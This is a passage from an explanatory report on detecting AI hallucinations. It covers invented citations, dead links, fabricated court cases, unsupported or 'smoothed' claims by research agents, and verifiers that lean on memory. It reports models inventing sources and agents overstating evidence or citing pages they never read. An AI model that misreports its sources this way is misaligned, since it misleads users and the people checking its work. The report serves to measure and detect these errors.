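| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law papers) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

An estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared across the four collections in 2025. The data end in August, so this estimate assumes that the trend continued to December. Many papers had a few invented references, but papers in which at least half the references had no match remained rare. A reviewer who checks two or three references in a long list would usually miss the invented ones.

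Existing safeguards missed most hallucinated references. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent citations in arXiv submissions got past moderators, who screen preprints before they appear but don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

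### Why an unmatched title is not proof

A monitor has to judge references one at a time, so it can't subtract a baseline. Zhao and colleagues warn that their method can fail on obscure publications and heavily mathematical documents, and works poorly in fields where references customarily omit the title. In these cases, "not found in these databases" is a more accurate verdict than "fabricated".

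The search can also pass a bad reference. It tests only the title, so it accepts a real title with the wrong authors or year. It may accept an invented title too, because Google Scholar may create an entry for a non-existent work once a published paper cites it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. Their fifth step clears a title that several papers cite, so an invented reference that authors copy from one another could eventually pass.

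Checking more fields closes part of this gap. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, looked up references in CrossRef, another publication database, as well as in OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and scored each candidate from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

Title similarity here is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A reference with an exactly matching title but entirely wrong authors and the wrong year scores 60. Naser confirmed references scoring 80 or more and labelled the rest hallucinated, so this one would fail, but it would pass Zhao and colleagues' title search.

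The stricter test also creates false alarms. Naser applied it to 69,557 citations from ten models without search access, and the hallucination rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But 58.3% of the citations labelled hallucinated scored between 65 and 79, a range that Naser calls "probable real". GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for 75 citations in that range and found 71. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the rates to between 9.3% and 23.8% and changes the order of the models. Many of the citations labelled hallucinated were probably faulty references to real papers, with mistakes in the details that would not stop a reader from finding the paper.

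### Checking papers without a database

Naser also tested two ways to screen references before looking them up. The first is to check whether several models produce the same title. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of titles from two models and 95.6% of titles from three or more. An invented title has many possible wordings, so two models seldom produce the same one, while a well-known paper appears many times in the training data of both.

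The 95.6% figure may be too high for references that models recall from memory. Some of Naser's prompts told the models to choose from a supplied list of papers, and models that choose from the same list will often agree on real papers. The pooled results seem to include these answers. When models had to recall papers, 55% of the citations failed for "seminal" work and 74% for "recent" work, compared with 42% across all the data.

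Models are also more likely to agree on well-known papers. The median confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the fields tested. A real but little-known paper is therefore likely to come from only one model and fail the test. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models come from the same family. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs shared 15% to 25%. An operator who uses this filter should choose models from different developers and look up the rejected references instead of deleting them.

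The second method is a classifier that uses only the text of the reference. Naser gave it 27 features, such as the number of authors, the length of the journal's name and whether the reference has a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to papers. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.876. Invented references tended to have simpler author lists. "Et al." appeared in 5% of them, compared with 22% of the confirmed ones.

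On models whose citations were not in the training data, the classifier's AUROC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. Over half of the "hallucinated" examples were probably real papers with errors, so the classifier partly learned to recognise untidy references. Each check takes less than a millisecond, and Naser estimates that the classifier could avoid 40% to 60% of database searches. It is a reasonable way to decide which references to look up first, but a poor basis for telling a user that a paper doesn't exist.

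### Web links: does the page load, and did it ever?

A program checks a link by requesting the page and reading the *HTTP status code*, a three-digit number that the web server returns. A code of 200 means the request succeeded, 404 means the server has no page at that address, 403 means the server refuses access, and 429 means the program has sent too many requests. Codes that start with 5 indicate a fault on the server.

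When a link returns a 404, the model may have invented it, or the page may have existed and since disappeared, which is common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates the two cases with the Wayback Machine, a public archive that has saved copies of web pages for decades. The paper calls a link *non-resolving* if the request fails to connect or returns an error other than 403. It classes a non-resolving link as *stale* if the archive has a copy from any date, since the page once existed, and as hallucinated if the archive has none.

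They applied this to answers that ten models with web access gave to 100 research questions. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of links did not resolve, and 3% to 13% were hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate and gave about 113 links per question. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current rates may differ.

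Knowing whether dead links are stale or hallucinated can help an operator find out why they occur. Links from OpenAI's deep research agent failed to resolve 10.1% of the time, but nearly two thirds of those dead links were stale, which suggests that the agent found real pages through an outdated search index. Four other OpenAI models had no stale links, so every link that failed was apparently invented. A fresher index would help the deep research agent, while the system would have to stop the other four models from writing addresses from memory.

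Both parts of the test are biased. The archive is missing some real pages, and these look hallucinated once they go offline, which inflates the hallucination rate. Rao and colleagues still describe their rates as lower bounds because they think other errors outweigh this one. But they don't measure how many vanished pages the archive missed, so it is safer to treat 3% to 13% as an estimate that could be off in either direction.

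Blocked pages cause the opposite bias. Many academic publishers return 403 to any automated request, and in a second test, on questions written by experts, 7% to 17% of each model's links returned this code. Leaving these links out of the non-resolving count misses any that are dead or invented. This error seems small, because when Rao and colleagues opened 383 of these links in a real browser, all but about one led to a working site, though usually to a paywall or a page that blocks robots. A monitor that counted 403 as a failure would therefore flag many genuine journal articles.

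Rate limits can distort the results even more. About 18% of GPT-5.1's links in the second test went to Reddit, which restricts automated requests. After spot checks, Rao and colleagues counted these links as working, which gave a non-resolving rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as failures would have raised the rate to 26.7%.

### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues turned the method into a free tool, urlhealth, which consists of 83 lines of code. It gives each link one of four labels:

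- LIVE: the server returns 200.
- DEAD: the server returns 404, and the archive has a copy.
- LIKELY_HALLUCINATED: the server returns 404, and the archive has no copy.
- UNKNOWN: the server returns any other code, or the connection fails.

They then let three models call the tool while answering 435 of the expert questions, so that a model could replace a bad link before finishing its answer. The non-resolving columns below count links that the tool labelled DEAD or LIKELY_HALLUCINATED. The last column covers every link the models proposed while answering.

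| Model | Non-resolving, without the tool | Non-resolving, with the tool | UNKNOWN, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the rates below 1% leave out the UNKNOWN links. In a browser test of 600 such links from earlier answers, 11% were dead. If the same share is dead here, counting them would add one to two percentage points to each model's rate. A monitor could also open UNKNOWN links in a browser, which is slower than reading a status code but shows whether many of them work.

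The model also has to act on the result. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, in one case over 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed. Instead of relying on the model, an operator can use ordinary code to remove any link that the tool labels as dead or probably invented.

A status of 200 doesn't prove that the page exists either. Some websites return it even for addresses that don't exist, and show a "page not found" message or their home page. An invented link to such a site passes unless the monitor also reads the page.

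### Court cases: volume, series and page

Fabricated court citations became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court challenged them, they supplied what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Because a model can make up a source's text as well as its citation, an existence check needs a record that is independent of the model.

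American court decisions are easy to look up because each has a short reference in a fixed form. For example, "576 U.S. 644" means page 644 of volume 576 of the *United States Reports*, a series of books (called a *reporter*), where *Obergefell v. Hodges* begins. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a service that finds such references in a text and searches for them among 18.1 million citations in CourtListener, the non-profit's free database of court decisions. The service reports its results as HTTP status codes.

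| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Found | 576 U.S. 644 |
| 404 | Correct form, but not in the database | 1 U.S. 200 |
| 400 | The database knows no such reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| 300 | Matches more than one decision | 1 H. 150 |
| 429 | Not looked up, because the request had more than 250 citations | – |

The monitor must handle every status code. If it flags only 404, it will pass "33 Umbrella 422" and every citation after the 250th in a long document.

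The case name has to match as well. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The reference 995 F.2d 348 is real but belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so a search for the reference alone would find a decision and pass the citation. Free Law Project's service returns the record of the decision it finds, so a program can compare the names.

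Liu and colleagues used both tests to measure how often ChatGPT's default models invent cases. They gave eight versions the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, a subscription database. The share of hallucinated citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous.

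### Fabricated citations in court filings

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The coverage is best for the United States. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Lee's separate count for Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

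The number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November, with more than five weeks of the quarter left. Charlotin credits the fall mainly to better models and tools. With a few exceptions, the database includes only cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it can't show how many fabrications went unnoticed.

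Less use of AI probably doesn't explain the fall. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the complaints it examined from 2026 in Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. That estimate is uncertain because one detector of AI-written text flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Liu and colleagues' results don't support steady improvement in the models, but their tests stopped at GPT-5.1, a year before Charlotin's latest figures.

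Lawyers have several free ways to check a filing. Free Law Project launched a citation lookup service for developers in 2024, and Hicks describes a search page for single citations and a connector that lets AI assistants search CourtListener. The organisation is still building a tool to flag decisions that later courts have overturned. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (October 2026) announced Mellea-LRC, an open-source program that extracts the case citations from a document and checks whether each is authentic and supports the text. The team tried it on 26 court filings with false citations, but the announcement gives no error rate. The program takes about eight minutes per document, which is fast enough for a lawyer checking a filing but far too slow for a live customer chatbot.

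Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,300 excerpts that included non-existent cases, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misrepresented rulings. Their best system, in which GPT-5 searched legal databases over several steps, found 82.8% of the errors with an F1 of 60.5%. This implies a precision of about 48%, so roughly half of its flags were wrong. It reliably spotted non-existent cases and mismatched names, the two errors that a plain lookup can also find. It needed 16.9 steps per excerpt on average, and restricted access to legal databases limited its performance. To check whether a case exists, a monitor should start with the lookup and use an agent only for citations that the database doesn't contain.

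### Looking up the invented Act

Claim 4 cites a statute, so the monitor can't verify it with the paper index or the court database. Free Law Project's service doesn't cover statutes. If the monitor sent it the shop's answer, the service would return an empty list because it found no case citations to check, and a badly written program could treat that result as "no errors". A paper index doesn't contain most real Acts, so failing to find this one there wouldn't show that it doesn't exist.

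The link is easier to test. If the chatbot invented the address, the server will probably return 404, the archive will have no copy, and urlhealth will label the link LIKELY_HALLUCINATED. That label is good evidence that the link is fake but weaker evidence that the Act is, since a model can attach a wrong address to a real law. If the chatbot instead linked to the home page of a government website, urlhealth would label the link LIVE and the claim would pass, even though the Act doesn't exist.

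The right record to check is an official database of legislation. If the shop is British, that is the UK government's database, which lists every Act of Parliament passed in 2019. The Consumer Returns Act is not among them. The failed search is strong evidence that the Act does not exist because the list is complete, which cannot be guaranteed for any index of papers. The monitor can mark the Act as non-existent, provided that it has extracted the title correctly and that the answer refers to British law.

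For laws, the program should require the exact title and year, after normalising capitals and spacing. Britain has a Consumer Rights Act 2015, and changing six characters turns the invented title into the real one. The invented title is 25 characters long, so a program that measures similarity by character would rate the two as 76% alike. A threshold loose enough to allow for typing errors in a paper's long title might accept this as a match.

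A shop that cites only a few laws and web pages could avoid most of this work by keeping an approved list. The chatbot would choose an entry by number, and ordinary code would insert the title and link. Rao and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for research agents, allowing them to cite only pages they have visited.

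## Does the cited source support the claim?

A cited source can exist without supporting the claim. Suppose the shop's chatbot had linked claim 2, the refund within 5 working days, to the shop's returns policy. The link would open a page about refunds, so the citation would pass an existence check even though the policy gives 10 working days. To find this error, the monitor has to compare the claim with the text of the source.

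### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced the ALCE benchmark and two measures that researchers still use. In ALCE, a system answers a question from a collection of 100-word passages and cites up to three of them for each sentence. An NLI model then checks the citations.

*Citation recall* is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0.

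*Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has full support and the citation is not *irrelevant*. It is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- the passage does not entail the sentence by itself;
- the sentence's other cited passages entail it without this one.

Both measures grade the answer, whereas the precision and recall in the first section grade a detector.

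Suppose the chatbot writes "You can return an item within 30 days of delivery" and cites two passages. Passage A is the returns policy, and passage B is a page about how long parcels take to arrive. Together they entail the sentence, so its citation recall is 1. Passage A scores 1 for precision because it entails the sentence by itself. Passage B scores 0 because it does not entail the sentence by itself and A is enough without it. The citation precision is the average of these scores, 1/2. A customer who opens B wastes a little time but is not misled, so Gao and colleagues give recall priority.

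The automatic scores matched human labels on 85.1% of sentences for recall and 77.6% of citations for precision. When the program marked a citation as irrelevant, people agreed only 66% of the time.

Partial support explains many of these false alarms. Suppose a sentence gives the 30-day return period and the 10-day refund period, and cites both the policy and a help page that covers only refunds. The policy entails the whole sentence by itself and the help page doesn't, so the help page scores 0. The human annotators counted such a citation as good because it confirms part of the sentence. The NLI model has no label for partial support, and Gao and colleagues got poor results when they asked ChatGPT to detect it, though a current judge might do better.

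High citation scores don't guarantee a good answer. Copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing it scored 98.7% on both measures, but the resulting answers contained fewer than half as many of the correct facts as ChatGPT's did. The scores also become less reliable when a system uses them to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues drew four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On one dataset, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points but the score from human raters by only 4.6.

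Adding citations after writing the answer works badly. When ChatGPT wrote from retrieved passages, its citation recall on the same dataset was 73.6%. When it wrote without those passages and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, recall was 26.7%.

### Working links with unsupported facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, applied a similar check to the open web. Their study, from May 2026, covers research agents built on 14 models and lists 130 test questions. A program splits each report into sentences, pairs them with their citations and fetches the cited pages. Each pair then goes through three tests:

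1. The link opens.
2. The page is about the same subject as the sentence.
3. The page supports the facts in the sentence, including numbers and dates.

The first test needs no language model, and a judge carries out the other two. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Facts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
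| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Twelve of the 14 models scored above 94% on links, but factual support ranged from 24% to 77%. A reader who clicks a citation will nearly always find a working page on the right subject, which makes the unsupported claims harder to notice.

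Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, an agent could make. With a limit of 2, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims. This fell to 46% with a limit of 10 and 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58% over the same range. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which the models still find suitable pages but mix up the facts as the pages accumulate.

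Some of these failures may come from the measurement. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to the uncited sentences before it. A four-sentence paragraph with one citation at the end therefore produces four pairs. If the page supports only the last sentence, the paragraph scores 25%, even if the citation was meant only for that sentence. A model that cites once per paragraph could score lower than an equally accurate model that cites every sentence.

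The judge also compares each sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both. ALCE would join the pages and pass it. The judge fails a claim both when the page contradicts it and when the judge is uncertain, so a score of 17% doesn't mean that 83% of the claims were false. Longer searches probably lead to reports that combine more sources, so these effects could account for part of the fall.

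The samples may also be small. Every model's rate of producing a cited report is a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, which suggests 30 questions per model instead of 130. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of citations behind each figure in the search test, but GPT-5.4's starting score of 78.6% could come from 11 correct citations out of 14. The direction of the change is plausible because both models' scores fell, but its size is uncertain.

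### Claims that drop their source's qualifications

A claim can mislead even when the cited source supports it. Suppose the chatbot writes "The shop refunds returned items within 10 working days" and cites the policy. The policy's last sentence supports this, but the chatbot has left out the exception in the sentence before it, which rules out refunds for opened software.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied this problem in research reports. They call a conclusion *smoothed* if some of the evidence supports it but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. Their October 2026 study describes three common patterns:

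- *Unsupported composition.* The sources show that three techniques can each reduce a model's computing costs. The report concludes that the techniques will keep a huge model fast when used together, which no source tested.
- *Scope expansion.* One type of image model needed less computing power than another in particular comparisons. The report presents this as a general advantage.
- *Premature closure.* The sources show that a training method reduces a problem. According to the report, it "fundamentally resolves" the problem.

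Citation recall can miss all of these because it checks only whether the passages cited for a sentence support it. SmoothScore, a method from Singha Roy and colleagues, also checks for evidence against the claim.

1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, keeping their qualifications.
2. One agent searches all the documents cited in the report for evidence that supports each conclusion. Another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
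3. A language model groups the evidence by topic, such as cost or accuracy, so that findings on the same point stand together.
4. A judge scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means that it is materially smoothed.

On a benchmark of 65 research questions, the share of materially smoothed conclusions was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 29% for GPT Luna 5.6, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true shares may be lower, because in a test on 73 claims, a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored that high. How strongly a claim may be worded is also partly a matter of opinion. Two human annotators gave the same score to 58% of claims and were within one point of each other on 96%.

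One likely cause is that agents cite pages they haven't read. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts, typically about 585 characters long, which often leave out the limitations discussed in the full article.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested two remedies: giving the model the full text of the cited documents, and instructing it to match its claims to the evidence. The table shows the share of materially smoothed conclusions on 61 of the questions.

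| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Telling a model to mention exceptions is of limited use if its input doesn't include them. The shop's chatbot already receives the whole policy, so the instruction alone might be enough.

### Tracing an error to one agent

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. One condenses the search results, another writes notes from them, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. A fact or its citation can go wrong at any handover. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for locating these errors. It compares each agent's output with the material that agent received and checks for four types of error.

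| Error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent's input does not fully support the sentence |
| Reliance on uncited input | The agent used information that arrived without a citation |
| Uncited output | The input had citations, but the agent dropped them all |
| Insufficient citations | The agent kept some citations but not all that the sentence needs |

To trace an error, the method starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support, and checks whether the agent that wrote it made one of the four errors. If not, the method finds the passages that agent relied on and checks the agent that wrote those. It repeats this until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

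Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three open-source systems on 20 questions. In NVIDIA's AI-Q, they traced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of all the errors in those reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which runs every agent on the same small model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. The distinction helps developers make repairs, because they can restore a lost citation but have to remove an invented fact.

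The 84.7% figure probably overstates the orchestrator's share of the errors. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's output separately, AI-Q's note-writing agent made mistakes in 71% of its sentences and the orchestrator in 31%. Many of the bad notes may never have reached the report, but the trace also runs backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If the note-writer invented a fact and the orchestrator then lost its citation, the method would attribute the error only to the orchestrator. The labels also matched the human ones on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

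The results still suggested two simple fixes for AI-Q: telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and giving it excerpts from the original pages instead of the notes. Each fix raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70% on 50 questions. The standard errors were three to four points, so chance may account for some of the gain.

To trace errors this way, an operator has to log what every agent received and wrote. Hirsch and colleagues also checked claims against the page text saved in the log instead of fetching the pages again, which avoids paywalls and pages that have since changed.

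### Checking expert-level claims against full texts

Some claims about a research paper can be checked only against its full text. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that described SimpleQA, a set of test questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper it cited is real, but SimpleQA's questions had to have answers that would not change over time. A checker that sees only the title and a search excerpt could easily miss the error.

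HalluHard is a benchmark of 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding, each followed by two more in the same conversation. Outside coding, its judge assesses each claim separately.

1. It extracts claims together with the references given for them.
2. It searches the web for each claim, up to five times, and downloads full pages and PDFs.
3. It selects the most relevant parts, up to about 1,500 words.
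4. It gives one verdict on whether the reference is real and correct, and another on whether the source supports the content. A claim is a hallucination if it fails either test.

Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims. Its content verdicts matched the students' agreed labels 87.9% of the time, against 81.8% for SAFE, an earlier checker that reads only search excerpts. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of claims. In a sample of this size, the judge's lead over SAFE is about seven claims.

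On research questions, web search cut the rate of bad references by about 80% for both models in the table below. It reduced content errors less, by about 30% for GPT-5.2 and 65% for Claude Opus 4.5, and they remained far more common than bad references.

| Model | Reference, no search | Reference, with search | Content, no search | Content, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
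| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Onweller and colleagues used a different method and found the same gap between how often cited sources are real and how often they support the stated facts, so one study's way of pairing sentences with citations is unlikely to be the only cause. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from a link. Newer models may do better.

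A claim that matches its cited paper may still be wrong if the paper is outdated or disputed. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks claims, including those with no citation, against the wider scientific literature. This tests factuality, whereas the other checks in this section test faithfulness to the cited source. The verifier reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then rereads each document for details the summary may have missed, and repeats these steps until it has enough evidence or reaches its limit.

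Testing such a verifier requires correct labels, which are hard to get. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in their own fields and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. About four in five of these were unsupported, so rejecting every claim would have scored around 80%, and the specialists must have accepted many unsupported claims.

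Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9% over three further rounds as reviewers, in which they saw an AI verifier's verdict and evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label and decided which was right. A correct AI verdict led them to fix a mistake in 22.4% of cases, while a wrong one led them to change a correct label in 2.8%. An organisation that passes doubtful answers to staff should therefore include the evidence the checker found.

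The verifier was 83.4% accurate against the revised labels when it ran on GPT-4.1, while the best checker that relied on search excerpts reached 58.5% with the same model. The labels may favour the verifier, because versions of it supplied the verdicts in two of the three review rounds. About 14% of the claims it accepted were unsupported. It cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together reduced this to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. Checking a 200-claim report one claim at a time would cost $232, which could be reasonable for a medical review but not for routine customer questions.

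### Does the verifier use the evidence or its memory?

A language model that checks a claim may have been trained on information that shows whether the claim is true. It can then give the right verdict without using the source, and it may accept a claim that the source doesn't mention. Deng, Cao and colleagues devised a test for this problem in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (September 2026).

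1. The verifier receives a claim and a document. It labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and lists the sentences it used.
2. A program deletes those sentences, and the verifier tries again.
3. The program repeats this until there have been four rounds of deletion.

Once the evidence is gone, the correct response is "not enough information". The test measures how often the verifier still gives the original correct label:

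share of accuracy kept = accuracy after deletion / accuracy before deletion

The table shows results on FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia.

| Verifier | Accuracy before deletion | Kept after one round | Kept after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
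| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on deleted evidence | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

The figures after one round overstate the role of memory, because a document often contains a second sentence that supports the same claim, and a verifier that finds it is working properly. Results after four rounds are better evidence, though some support may still remain. GPT-4o-mini kept 22% of its accuracy on FEVER after four rounds, but less than 4% on three collections of scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims. The model may remember well-known facts from Wikipedia, or the FEVER documents may contain more sentences that support the same claim.

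Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 96.2% but almost removed the verifier's response to missing evidence. Deng and colleagues attribute this to memory. A simpler possible explanation is that the training data included no claims labelled "not enough information", so the model may have learned never to use that label.

Deng and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on each claim twice, first with the complete document, where the correct output is the usual label and the supporting sentences, and then with those sentences deleted, where the correct output is "not enough information". The resulting verifier kept at most 8% of its accuracy after one round of deletion on the three collections it had not been trained on. They tested only small or older models, so a larger current judge might behave differently.

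The shop can run a version of this test on its own verifier. The claim "Refunds arrive within 10 working days" agrees with the policy, so the verdict should be "supported". If staff delete the policy's sentence about refunds, the verdict should change to "not mentioned". If they instead change the 10 in the policy to 20, the verdict should no longer be "supported". A verifier that still accepts the claim after either change is not relying on the policy.

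## How does disagreement between repeated answers reveal a hallucination?

A monitor that has no source to check an answer against can ask the model the same question several more times and compare the answers. The answers tend to agree if the model has learned the fact and vary if it is guessing. In an example from *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), a model is asked three times for the capital of France. It will output "Paris" each time if it has learned the answer, but might output "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin" if it hasn't.

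Answers vary because a model draws each token at random, according to its computed probabilities. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) compare two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" gets a high probability because the training text often mentions him. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, so repeated draws produce different ones. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen.

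Comparing samples reveals *unstable errors*, wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call them "confabulations". In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The method doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, as Farquhar acknowledged when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work.

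### SelfCheckGPT: comparing each sentence with the samples

In early 2023, most ways of checking an answer required either the model's token probabilities or an external database. SelfCheckGPT needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on models available only through a company's interface. It generates the main answer at temperature 0 and *N* samples at temperature 1. It then scores each sentence of the main answer from 0 (consistent with the samples) to 1 (probably hallucinated).

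One version uses an NLI model, with a sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. For sample *i*, it calculates

*d*ᵢ = *P*(contradiction) / [*P*(entailment) + *P*(contradiction)]

and the sentence's score is the average over the samples:

score = (1/*N*) Σ *d*ᵢ

Suppose the main answer says that refunds arrive within 5 working days, and the values of *d* for four samples are 0.05, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90. The score is 0.70, because one sample agrees and three give a different period.

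The formula leaves out the neutral label, which makes *d* unreliable when a sample doesn't mention the point. If the NLI model gives such a sample probabilities of 0.02 for entailment, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.97 for neutral, *d* is 0.33. Swapping the first two probabilities raises *d* to 0.67, although the sample is equally uninformative in both cases.

The prompt version uses a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is again the average. A sample that doesn't mention the point should get a "no", so this version treats omission as evidence against the sentence. That helps catch invented details, but it penalises a correct detail that most samples omit.

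Manakul and colleagues also tried simpler comparisons. One uses BERTScore to find the most similar sentence in each sample. Another counts how often each word occurs across all answers and scores a sentence by its rarest word, since a date or name that appears only once in 20 samples is suspicious.

### The WikiBio experiment

To test these versions, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and drew 20 samples for each. Human annotators judged 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences entirely wrong, 33.1% partly wrong and 27.0% accurate.

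The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would get a score equal to the share of sentences that are wrong. The harder test excludes wholly invented passages and measures only how well a method finds sentences that are entirely wrong. The last column gives the correlation between each method's scores for whole passages and the human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

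| Method | Wrong sentences | Harder test | Correlation, whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0% | 29.7% | – |
| GPT-3's token probabilities (average) | 83.2% | 38.9% | 0.57 |
| Samples, BERTScore | 82.0% | 46.0% | 0.58 |
| Samples, rarest word | 85.6% | 41.0% | 0.65 |
| Samples, NLI | 92.5% | 45.2% | 0.74 |
| Samples, prompt | 93.4% | 53.2% | 0.78 |

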